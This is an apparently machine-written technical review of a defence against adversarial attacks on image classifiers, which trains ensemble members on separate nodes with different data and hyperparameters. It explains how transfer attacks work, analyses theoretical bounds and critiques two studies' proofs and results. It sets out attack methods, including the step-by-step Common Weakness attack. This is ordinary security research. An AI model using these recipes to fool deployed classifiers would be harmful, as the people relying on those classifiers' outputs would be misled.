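# Training ensemble members on separate nodes, with different hyperparameters and data, as a defence against adversarial attacks

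## Adversarial attacks and training across several nodes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using weights, numbers set by training on labelled pictures. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that someone who has the weights can compute a change to a picture that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the network return a wrong label. The paper named these altered pictures adversarial examples and showed that those made for one network often work on others. An attacker can therefore make them using their own network and use them against one they have never had access to.

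In one proposed defence, several participants, called nodes, each train a model on their own part of the data with their own training settings, and the models' combined output decides the label. The hope is that a picture altered to fool one model will not fool enough of the others to change that label.

### How an attack works

Write x for the picture (a list of numbers), y for its correct label, and L for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker leaves the weights alone, changes the input, and pushes the loss up:

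x′ = x + δ, where δ maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change small. The studies discussed here mostly measure the change with the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and set ε = 8/255. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means that every red, green and blue value may move by up to 8 steps. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 pixel colour picture at once.

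Small changes to the inputs are enough for an attack because their effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works through the simplest case, a model whose output is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96m, although each input moves by at most about 3% of its range. For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture instead of the weights. Taking a single step δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL) is called the "fast gradient sign method".

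Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, prefer an attack that takes many small steps and moves the picture back inside the permitted range after each one (projected gradient descent). They also use this attack during training. For each training picture, they find the δ that raises the loss most, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the picture with that δ added. This is adversarial training, the standard defence and the obvious baseline for judging any other.

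By convention, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses 8/255 for small pictures and 4/255 for larger ones, following earlier work that chose bounds within which the true label should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at 8/255 the leaderboard's bundle of attacks, AutoAttack, leaves traces that even simple detectors pick up almost every time, and that results on low-resolution pictures generalise poorly to larger ones. Most of the evidence for training on separate nodes comes from small pictures, so the criticism about resolution applies directly to it. The criticism about detection applies less clearly, because the same paper finds other attack methods much harder to detect.

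### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute the gradient directly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also includes full knowledge of the training data and settings in its definition, and treats such attacks mainly as a worst-case test.

A transfer attacker does not have the target's weights. They train or download another model, the surrogate, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the altered picture to the target. The case for this defence rests mainly on two studies. The first, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), concentrates on transfer attacks because people with few resources can carry them out. In the usual experimental set-up, the attacker knows the target's architecture, training data and settings, and lacks only the finished weights.

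A query attacker sends inputs to the target and uses the answers to improve the perturbation. The attack is called score-based if the target returns probabilities and decision-based if it returns only a label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), the second main study, allows 500. Query attacks overlap with transfer attacks, since some attackers query the target to train their surrogate.

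All three attack a finished model. (Poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training itself, is a separate danger that matters when strangers run the nodes.) Any of them may know which defence is in place and design an attack around it, called an adaptive attack. NIST insists on adaptive tests because researchers have repeatedly published defences that stopped weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

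### Counting successes

A model that correctly labels 90 of 100 test pictures before any attack has a clean accuracy of 90%. If an attacker then alters all 100, the model might still label 54 of those 90 correctly and get the other 36 wrong. Of the 10 it already had wrong, 8 might keep the same wrong label and 2 might switch to a different wrong one.

Croce and colleagues would count the 54 pictures that still have the correct label and report a robust accuracy of 54%. Under the formulas in the two main studies, every changed label is a success for the attacker and robust accuracy is the remaining share of pictures, so the attacker has 38 successes and robust accuracy is 62%.

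The two counts can differ by as much as the share of pictures the model misclassified before the attack. The choice between them therefore matters more as clean accuracy falls, and dividing the data among nodes lowers it. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have a clean accuracy of 10% on a balanced ten-class test and, by the second count, a robust accuracy of 100%. No result in the experiments is that extreme, but Andreina and colleagues list one configuration with 79% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy against one of their attacks, which the stricter count could hardly produce. Zimmer and Karame print an equivalent formula but describe the quantity as accuracy on the adversarial examples, so it is less certain which count they used.

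Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every permitted perturbation, and nobody can check every perturbation for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A weak attack can put that bound well above the true value, so a reported robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named.

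### Four ways to train

In central training, one party holds all the data and produces one model. A full-data ensemble combines the outputs of several models, each trained on the whole training set. In the version Zimmer and Karame test, the models differ only in their random starting weights.

In federated learning, each node keeps its data, trains locally and sends model updates to a server, which merges them into a single set of weights. In decentralised or gossip-based learning, the nodes exchange models directly, without a server. A separately trained ensemble also leaves the data on the nodes, but each node keeps its own model and only the outputs are combined, so the nodes can use different network designs and training settings. The two main studies call this arrangement "distributed ML", a term that other authors also use for federated learning.

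| Arrangement | Data behind each model | What the parties merge | What the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | Whole training set | Nothing | One model |
| Full-data ensemble | Whole training set, for every member | Outputs | Several models, same data |
| Federated or gossip-based learning | Each node's own part | Weights | One merged model |
| Separately trained ensemble | Each node's own part | Outputs | Several models, different data |

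Suppose three nodes divide 50,000 labelled pictures without overlap, so that each holds about 16,700. In the procedure of Andreina and colleagues, each node sets aside a fifth of its share, uses it to find training settings that work well on its own data, and then trains its model. When a user submits a picture, every node receives it and sends back a probability for each label. No training pictures or weights leave the nodes. The service operator averages the three probabilities for each label and returns the label with the highest average.

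Suppose nodes A, B and C give "cat" probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and "dog" 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The averages are 0.70 and 0.22, so the ensemble answers "cat". An attacker then submits an altered version of the image, built using a surrogate that resembles A's model. A's output changes to 0.20 for "cat" and 0.70 for "dog", while B (0.65 and 0.25) and C (0.55 and 0.35) change little. "Cat" still wins, by 0.47 to 0.43. But if A's output had changed to 0.10 and 0.85, "dog" would have won by 0.48 to 0.43, even though two of the three nodes still favoured "cat". Under averaging, the result therefore depends on how confidently nodes err as well as how many err. Zimmer and Karame average the raw scores that come before the probabilities, where one extreme value can have even more influence.

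The nodes can divide the data in two ways. In an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) split, every node gets the same mix of classes. In a non-i.i.d. split, the mixes differ, so one node may hold many images of cats and few of trucks. Both studies test both splits, running all the nodes on a single machine. "Separate nodes" therefore means separate data and training runs, and the experiments don't test the effects of slow networks or nodes that drop out.

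### Training settings and datasets

Training corrects the weights θ in many small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule that Zimmer and Karame study, one step is:

g = (average gradient of the loss over B pictures) + λθ

v = μ · (previous v) + g

new θ = θ − η · v

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Momentum μ sets how much of the previous step carries over into the current one. Weight decay λ pulls the weights towards zero, and the batch size B is the number of pictures used to compute each step. For small pictures, the default values of these four hyperparameters are η = 0.1, μ = 0.9, λ = 0.0005 and B = 128. Andreina and colleagues tune only η, μ and λ.

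Three other choices are categorical rather than numerical. The architecture is the type, number and wiring of the network's layers, and common examples are VGG19 and ResNet18. The optimiser is the update rule, such as SGD or Adam. The scheduler is the rule that changes the learning rate during training, usually by lowering it. Older papers use different categories. Szegedy and colleagues, for instance, list the number of layers among the "hyper-parameters". The distinction matters here because the defence relies on varying the numerical settings, whereas a more familiar way to make ensemble members differ is to vary the architecture.

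The measurements come from three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. FashionMNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing, also in ten classes. ImageNet is much larger and harder to classify, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, but only a small part of the evidence uses it.

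### The claim and what would test it

An ensemble whose members are trained separately, with each node tuning its own hyperparameters, is claimed to withstand transfer attacks better than a single model or a full-data ensemble while losing little clean accuracy. Andreina and colleagues report large gains in robustness on CIFAR-10. The defence assumes that an attacker's surrogate, trained in the ordinary way on the full data, will resemble the nodes' models less than it resembles an ordinary target.

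The earliest evidence indicates that separate data and different settings do not stop adversarial examples from transferring between models. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half, trained networks on each half, and found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples still transferred. Examples also transferred between networks of different sizes. Those built on one small network caused a narrower one to misclassify 20.3% of pictures, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Separate data and different settings might still make transfer rarer, which can help an ensemble because the attacker has to change the combined output rather than just one model's.

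A single comparison cannot establish whether the claim holds. The defence divides the data and varies the hyperparameters together, so experiments have to vary each separately to show how much it contributes to the gain. They also have to compare the defence with ensembles whose members differ in architecture, optimiser or scheduler. A hyperparameter setting that hinders transfer attacks might help query attacks, which need no surrogate. An attacker who knows about the defence could also train surrogates in the same way, on divided data and with similar hyperparameters, which would remove much of the mismatch on which the defence depends.

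## Why an attack on one model works on another

A separately trained ensemble can stop transfer attacks only if different data and settings make its models fail on different images. Researchers measured how much this happens long before anyone proposed the defence. They used handwritten digits, large distortions and networks that are tiny by current standards, so their error rates don't apply to modern classifiers. Their experimental designs are still useful because they vary the settings and the data separately.

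### Early tests on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained several models on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale digits. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in weight decay (0.0001, 0.01 and 1). For each model, they looked for the smallest distortions that made it misclassify every training picture, then tested the other models on the distorted pictures. The classifier with a weight decay of 0.0001 misclassified 87.1% of the pictures built on the one with 0.01. The 0.01 classifier misclassified only 11.7% of those built on the 0.0001 classifier, hardly more than the 10% of unaltered training pictures it already got wrong.

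Some of this asymmetry probably comes from the size of the distortion. The classifier with more weight decay needed larger changes, averaging 0.1 against 0.062 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The result is still a problem for a defence that lowers weight decay on the nodes, because examples transferred well from more weight decay to less. However, these were linear classifiers, which are a poor guide to deep networks.

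The split-data test mentioned earlier used three small networks and divided the training digits into two halves of 30,000. Network A used the first half and had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Network B used the same half but had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C had A's layer sizes but used the other half. Adversarial examples were made from the test digits, first with the smallest distortion that worked (about 0.06) and then with that distortion scaled up to 0.1.

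| What differs between surrogate and target | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes only (A to B, B to A) | 26.2%, 6.3% | 98%, 96% |
| Data only (A to C, C to A) | 5.9%, 8.2% | 43%, 27% |
| Layer sizes and data (B to C, C to B) | 5.1%, 8.2% | 22%, 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

At the larger distortion, training the models on separate data cut the attacker's success from almost 100% to between 22% and 50%. This is the best early support for the defence, although 22% is still about eight times the error that random noise causes. Changing the layer sizes as well as the data did not consistently reduce the attacker's success any further.

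The rates in the middle column are low because an attack that looks for the smallest distortion stops as soon as the surrogate gives a wrong label, so a slightly different model may still label the picture correctly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, recommend that attackers use the whole permitted distortion to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible, because such examples transfer better. The right-hand column therefore better represents what a competent attacker would do.

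Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split 50,000 MNIST digits into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained a model on each set with each of five learning techniques. They then altered the 10,000 test digits to fool each of the 25 models and counted how many also fooled the other models of the same technique. The rate was at least 49% between every pair of neural networks and above 94% for logistic regression, a nearly linear technique. The neural networks all had the same design and training settings, so the result shows that separate data alone did not prevent transfer. However, the attack could change every pixel by 0.3 of its range, almost ten times the 8/255 usual for colour pictures today.

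Papernot and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five models, one from each of the five techniques, that classified digits by majority vote. Each model was trained on all 50,000 digits. Adversarial examples built on the logistic regression model fooled the ensemble 44.14% of the time. No source of examples fooled the neural network alone more than 38.27% of the time, so the ensemble did worse than its best member. An ensemble of very different models can still fail if several of them are easy to fool.

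The same paper shows that an attacker may not need the training data. A logistic regression surrogate was trained on an Amazon-hosted classifier's answers to 800 queries, and 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled that classifier. The figure for a Google-hosted classifier was 88.94%. Neither classifier was a separately trained ensemble, but the result suggests that keeping each node's data private will not by itself stop an attacker from training a useful surrogate.

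### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both adversarial examples and their transfer to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear approximation also shows which quantities determine how well an attack transfers.

Call the surrogate F and the target G, and write g_F and g_G for the gradients of their losses with respect to the picture x. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

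L_G(x + δ) ≈ L_G(x) + g_G · δ

The attacker cannot compute g_G and uses g_F in its place. Suppose the change may have a Euclidean length of at most ε (the l2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes). The surrogate's loss then rises fastest if the attacker moves straight along its gradient:

δ = ε · g_F / ‖g_F‖

Putting this δ into the first formula gives the effect on the target:

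rise in L_G ≈ ε · (g_G · g_F) / ‖g_F‖ = ε · ‖g_G‖ · S

Here S is the gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The attack is therefore more effective when the target is sensitive (‖g_G‖ is large) and when the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

Suppose the target's gradient has norm 2, ε is 0.5, and the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 before the attack. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss starts at about 0.10.

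| Gradient similarity | Rise in the target's loss | Probability of the correct label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

When the surrogate's and target's gradients have a cosine similarity of 1, as in the white-box case, the correct label may well lose to another. At 0.25, the correct label keeps most of its probability, and at 0.02 the attack has almost no effect. A surrogate with a similarity of 0.02 is no better than a guess, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The lower values are realistic. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of targets trained at various rates, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The median similarity was around 0.25 at high learning rates and approached 0 as the target's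 learning rate fell.

Demontis and colleagues linearise the loss in the same way and identify three factors that affect whether an attack transfers. The norm of the target's gradient and the alignment of the two models' gradients are already in the formula. The third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss. If that loss is very irregular, the attacker is likely to end at a peak that exists only in the surrogate, and the picture may not fool even the same kind of model trained on other data. They tested these factors on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

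The formula extends to an ensemble. If the ensemble's loss were the average of its members' losses, the rise would be the average of ε · ‖g‖ · S over the members. With three nodes whose gradients all have norm 2 and whose similarities to the surrogate are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.02, the rise would be about 0.10. Averaging therefore dilutes the damage to one vulnerable node, but it does not push the rise below the members' average. (Real nodes average probabilities or raw scores, so this is only a rough guide.)

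The success of a transfer attack therefore depends on how closely the members resemble the attacker's surrogate, and only indirectly on how much they differ from one another. If the gradients of three nodes are at right angles to each other, a surrogate's average similarity to them can be at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, but the median similarity at ordinary settings is already far below that. Zimmer and Karame attribute the robustness of separately trained ensembles partly to lower gradient similarity between the members, but their measurement and proof both concern similarity between a surrogate and a target.

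This calculation does not fully match the experiments. It limits the Euclidean length of the change, while the experiments limit its maximum norm (l∞). Under that limit the best single step is the fast gradient sign step, ε · sign(g_F), and the target's loss rises by ε · g_G · sign(g_F). The rise depends on whether the two gradients have the same signs at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive, which the ordinary cosine only approximates. The permitted changes are also large, with a Euclidean length of about 1.74 if all 3,072 values move by 8/255. Finally, strong attacks take several steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so the similarity at the original picture describes only the start of the attack.

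Over longer distances, the curvature of the loss also matters. The next term in the approximation is ½ · δᵀHδ, where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss with respect to the picture. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of H, this term can increase the loss by as much as ½ · σ · ε². With ε = 0.5 and σ = 4, that is 0.5, or 25 times the linear rise at a similarity of 0.02. An attacker moving in an unrelated direction would rarely get that much, but low gradient similarity cannot guarantee safety unless the target is also fairly smooth.

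### A bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. They count an attack as transferred if both models label the original picture correctly and both fail on the altered one. For an attack limited to Euclidean length ε, the probability of this is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε² )

as long as the denominator is positive. The terms are as follows:

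- ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on unaltered pictures.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label. It is high if both models always rule out wrong labels firmly. (For an attack that aims at one particular label, only that label counts.)
- B is an upper limit on the norm of both gradients.
- S̄ is the largest gradient similarity over all inputs.
- β limits how fast either gradient can change as the picture changes. A smooth model has a small β.

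If the angle between two gradients is θ, an attacker does best against both at once by moving in the direction halfway between them, at an angle of θ/2 to each. The square root in the bound is the cosine of this half-angle, √((1 + cos θ)/2). It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way and about 0.71 when they are at right angles, so even orthogonal gradients only modestly reduce the attacker's advantage in the bound.

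Zimmer and Karame want to adjust the target alone, so they give each model its own term:

ξ_F / ( ℓ_F − εB_F · (1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − σ̄_F ε² ) + ξ_G / ( ℓ_G − εB_G · (1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − σ̄_G ε² )

In this version, ℓ_F and ℓ_G are the smallest losses each model assigns to a wrong label, and B_F and B_G bound the norms of their gradients. This version also replaces β with σ̄, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian over the data, which is larger for less smooth models. The measure comes from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), who prefer it because it can be estimated from a sample of images.

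Both changes tighten the bound, but the published proof does not fully justify either. It starts from the upper bound in *TRS* and replaces it with a smaller expression, without showing that this expression is also an upper bound. The split is valid if the original argument bounds the two models separately before combining them, which seems likely but needs to be shown. Replacing β with σ̄ is more doubtful, because the loss along the attacker's path depends on the curvature at the altered pictures, and σ̄ covers only the curvature at unaltered ones.

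A more practical problem is that ℓ_min is a minimum over every picture in the distribution. If the target gives even one unaltered picture a wrong label with a probability of 0.9, the loss for that label is 0.105, so ℓ_min can be no higher. With εB = 1, as in the earlier example, the denominator is then negative and the bound does not apply. Real classifiers make confident mistakes like this, so the formula is useful at most as a guide to which quantities matter and in which direction.

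### Whether a less smooth target helps

Zimmer and Karame claim in Proposition 1 that the upper bound on transfer falls when the target becomes less smooth. With everything else fixed, however, their formula gives the opposite result. A less smooth target has a larger σ̄_G, which reduces the second denominator and so increases the fraction and the whole bound. Yang and colleagues interpret their own version this way, concluding that smoother models lower the limit on transfer.

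The argument for Proposition 1 also depends on Zimmer and Karame's claim that the hyperparameters that make a target less smooth lower its gradient similarity to the surrogate. A lower S̄ reduces both fractions, so the proposition holds only if the fall in similarity outweighs the rise in curvature. The proof contains no step that compares the two.

In an invented but plausible example, both models have an average loss of 0.1, a smallest wrong-label loss of 3, a gradient limit of 2 and a σ̄ of 2, with ε = 0.5. At a largest similarity of 0.25, the bound is 0.28. If the similarity falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the bound falls only to 0.25. If the target's σ̄ then rises to about 2.6, the bound returns to 0.28, and at a σ̄ of 4 it reaches 0.47. The target's gradient norm and average loss may also rise, which would increase the bound further.

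Zimmer and Karame measured both curvature and similarity. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian grew as the learning rate fell, so both effects are real. But they report the median similarity, while the bound uses the maximum. The spread of similarities also narrowed at low learning rates, so the maximum probably fell too, though by an unknown amount.

Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on transfer, which has roughly the form C − k · √(1 − S̲), where S̲ is the smallest gradient similarity. When the models become less smooth, C falls and k rises, so this lower limit drops while the upper limit rises. This weakens both the attacker's guarantee of success and the defender's guarantee of safety. Experiments are needed to determine whether the actual transfer rate rises or falls between the two limits.

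In the linear formula, the rise in loss depends on the product of the target's gradient norm and its similarity to the surrogate. A less smooth target will often have a larger norm but a lower similarity. If the norm doubles while the similarity halves, the rise in loss stays the same. Zimmer and Karame emphasise the similarity. In their account, an example built on a smooth surrogate lands where the boundary of an irregular target does not follow the surrogate's. They cite Demontis and colleagues in support, but that paper emphasises the norm. It finds that complex targets, which have larger input gradients, are more vulnerable to transferred attacks, and it recommends regularisation to make them less so. Its diagram of transfer shows examples from a simple surrogate fooling both simple and complex targets.

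Smoothness and similarity don't always increase together. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates adversarially, on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet). The larger the changes they allowed to the pictures, the smoother the models became, but the less similar their gradients were to those of ordinary models. This is the reverse of the pattern that Proposition 1 requires. Success against other models first rose and then fell as the allowed changes grew. These results don't refute the measurement for learning rates, because Zhang and colleagues varied the surrogate and used a different training method, but they do show that the pattern depends on what causes the change in smoothness.

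An earlier step in the argument is also weak. Hyperparameters act on the weights, but transfer depends on how the loss varies with the input image. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work that found that a lower learning rate, or a lower ratio of learning rate to batch size, leads training to sharper solutions, where the loss curves strongly as the weights change. They then assume that the loss also curves strongly as the input changes. Zhang and colleagues tested methods that smooth the loss with respect to the weights and found only a "marginal and unstable" effect with respect to the input. The check on 100 images supports the assumption for the learning rate on CIFAR-10, but the relation in the theory is more general.

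Dividing the data among nodes may also lower gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradients diverge when two models learn from different distributions, and they found lower similarity with all four ways they tried of modifying the training pictures or labels. Their explanation would apply to a non-i.i.d. split, which gives the nodes different distributions. An i.i.d. split gives every node a smaller sample of the same distribution, so any loss of similarity would need another cause, such as chance differences between small samples.

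The theory gives a plausible reason why low gradient similarity should help, but it does not establish that a less smooth target resists transfer attacks. The evidence for lowering the learning rate is the measured robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson and train ensemble members to be smooth as well as to have orthogonal gradients. They point out that two models can have orthogonal gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries lie arbitrarily close together, so one altered picture can cross both.

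### The Common Weakness attack

For their transfer attacks, Zimmer and Karame use the Common Weakness attack, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. It uses several surrogate models at once to create each altered picture. Older attacks of this kind average the surrogates' losses or raw scores and follow the gradient of the average. This can produce a picture that fools those surrogates but few other models, much as a model can overfit its training data.

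Chen and colleagues look at each surrogate's loss near its closest peak, the altered picture that would fool that surrogate best. At a distance d from the peak, the loss is lower by an amount that grows with its curvature and with d². They show that, averaged over the models, this drop is at most the average curvature times the average squared distance, provided that curvature and squared distance are uncorrelated, which they assume but do not prove. A good altered picture should therefore lie where the loss is high and flat, and close to the peaks of all the surrogates. They call such a point a common weakness.

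The attack has one component for each aim. Sharpness aware minimisation (SAM) searches for flat regions. Before each step, it moves the image slightly in the direction that weakens the attack and computes the next gradient there. This strengthens the attack where it is weakest near the current image, so it is more likely to still work on a slightly different model.

The cosine similarity encourager (CSE) brings the picture closer to all the peaks. Chen and colleagues show that the average squared distance to the peaks is at most a constant times the negative of the sum of the dot products between the surrogates' gradients, so the attacker wants those gradients to agree. A squared distance cannot be negative, so this bound can hold only where the dot products sum to zero or less, for instance near a point where the gradients cancel out and the joint attack has converged. Maximising the agreement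 directly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. CSE instead steps along each surrogate's gradient in turn, starting each step where the previous one ended. To a good approximation, the total movement favours directions on which the gradients agree. CSE also scales each gradient to the same length, so it favours a high cosine and a surrogate with a large gradient does not dominate.

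The full attack repeats these steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Average the surrogates' raw scores and move each pixel value by about 1/255 in the direction that makes the correct label more likely.
2. From that point, visit the surrogates one by one and take a step that raises the loss of each.
3. Add the total movement since the start of the round to a running average of earlier movements (the momentum).
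4. Return to the picture as it was before step 1, move each value by about 3/255 in the direction of the momentum, and bring the picture back inside the permitted range if necessary.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice what Zimmer and Karame allow. They used six surrogates, four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models, to attack 31 other models. When they combined the attack with another recent one, it fooled most ordinarily trained targets more than 99% of the time. It also succeeded 97.5% of the time against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the picture before classifying it. Against adversarially trained ResNets, it raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points over existing methods. It takes about twice as much computation as a standard momentum attack for the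 same number of rounds, but it beat the other attacks even when restricted to five rounds.

Chen and colleagues also tested the components separately. SAM improved the attack's success rate whether or not the target resembled a surrogate. CSE helped most when at least one surrogate was similar to the target. Against a vision transformer, an architecture unlike a ResNet, CSE raised the success rate by nearly 30 percentage points over the momentum attack, even though only one surrogate was a transformer. They explain that under simple averaging the other surrogates outweigh the similar one, while CSE preserves the similar surrogate's contribution.

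The robust accuracy that Zimmer and Karame report is for an attacker with ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with the default hyperparameters. The attack finds directions on which these models agree, and a node trained at a much lower learning rate may have gradients almost at right angles to them. But if one similar surrogate among six makes an attack much more effective, an attacker who suspects the defence might get better results by adding a few models trained at low learning rates on part of the data.

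## How the nodes are trained and what the first experiment found

Andreina and colleagues ran the first experiment on this defence. They divided the training images among 3, 5 or 7 nodes, let each node tune its own hyperparameters, and attacked the combined model with the Common Weakness attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed far fewer labels than it did against an ensemble trained on all the data. The nodes differed from that ensemble in both data and hyperparameters, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

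### Training and tuning

The nodes divide the CIFAR-10 training pictures without overlap, in an i.i.d. split in the standard version. Each node gets about 16,700 pictures if there are three nodes, 10,000 if there are five and 7,100 if there are seven. Training then takes four steps:

1. All the nodes start with the same architecture, optimiser and scheduler.
2. In the experiments that vary one or more of these, each node replaces it with a random draw from a list of 13 architectures, nine optimisers or five schedulers.
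3. Each node looks for the learning rate, momentum and weight decay that work best with its other choices. It uses Ray Tune, a program that runs many trial trainings with different values and compares the results. There are two rounds of up to 100 trials. In each trial, the node trains on 80% of its pictures and checks the result on the other 20%.
4. Each node trains its final model for 200 epochs, which means that it goes through its pictures 200 times.

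During training, the nodes also randomly flip, resize and crop their pictures to make up for having so few. The service then averages the trained models' probabilities, as in the earlier example.

The simplest version skips the second step, so the nodes share an architecture, an optimiser and a scheduler, and differ only in their data and tuned hyperparameters. Andreina and colleagues call this "independent tuning". Seven nodes may run 1,400 trials in total before the final training starts. Andreina and colleagues justify this much tuning by arguing that the operator of a real node would make some effort to reach an acceptable accuracy anyway.

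The nodes tune their hyperparameters only for accuracy. They don't test their models against attacks or compare settings with each other, so nothing forces their hyperparameters to differ. Two nodes with the same architecture and similar data could easily choose almost the same learning rate. Andreina and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to "diverse" hyperparameters, but they don't report the values the nodes chose.

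The paper reports the five configurations from which the experiments started. For each one, the researchers drew an architecture, an optimiser and a scheduler at random, redrew until a single model exceeded 90% accuracy on the test pictures, and then tuned its hyperparameters.

| Architecture | Optimiser | Scheduler | Learning rate | Momentum | Weight decay | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
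| VGG19 | SGD | CyclicLR | 0.0083 | 0.72 | 0.000026 | 90.1% |
| RegNetX-200MF | SGD with momentum | ReduceLROnPlateau | 0.0060 | 0.99 | 0.00010 | 92.6% |
| SimpleDLA | SGD with Nesterov momentum | CosineAnnealingLR | 0.033 | 0.87 | 0.000020 | 92.3% |
| GoogLeNet | NAdam | ExponentialLR | 0.00052 | 0 | 0.00041 | 91.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Adam | StepLR | 0.00069 | 0 | 0.000016 | 90.9% |

Each experiment ran once with each of five configurations, and the published results are averages over these runs. The 95% confidence intervals therefore measure how much the results vary between configurations, not between repeated runs of the same configuration.

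### The attacks and their surrogates

Andreina and colleagues used the full Common Weakness attack and two versions of it, one with only its SAM component and one with only its CSE component. Each attack altered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to 8/255. They consider the full attack the best strategy for an adaptive attacker who knows that the models have different architectures and settings. Such an attacker could also train surrogates on small, separate parts of the data, but the researchers report no test of this.

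The paper also doesn't name the surrogate models. The appendix it cites for the complete list of parameters contains the five starting configurations above, but doesn't identify them as the surrogates.

This gap makes the results harder to interpret. If the five starting models were the surrogates, one of them would have had the same architecture, optimiser and scheduler as the independently tuned nodes in every run. The CSE component works best when at least one surrogate resembles the target, so this would have been a fairly demanding test. But if the surrogates were ordinary models trained with the same public code as the full-data ensemble, they would have resembled that ensemble much more than they resembled the nodes, and part of the nodes' advantage would come from the choice of surrogates. The ten surrogates with default settings described earlier don't settle the question, because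 they belong to the later study by Zimmer and Karame.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares the full-data ensemble with independently tuned nodes. The mean is over the three attacks.

| Models | Number | Clean accuracy | SAM | CSE | Full attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data ensemble | 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Full-data ensemble | 5 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
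| Full-data ensemble | 7 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Independently tuned nodes | 3 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Independently tuned nodes | 5 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Independently tuned nodes | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The nodes' mean robust accuracy is about twice that of the full-data ensemble. The differences are 29, 35 and 37 percentage points, and the confidence intervals for the individual attacks extend at most 5 points either way, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

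A mean over attacks also overstates robustness, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. SAM alone worked best against the full-data ensemble, leaving a robust accuracy of 0.26 to 0.29, while the full attack worked best against the nodes, leaving 0.59, 0.69 and 0.73. Under the strongest attack on each, the nodes' advantage is even larger, at 33 to 44 percentage points.

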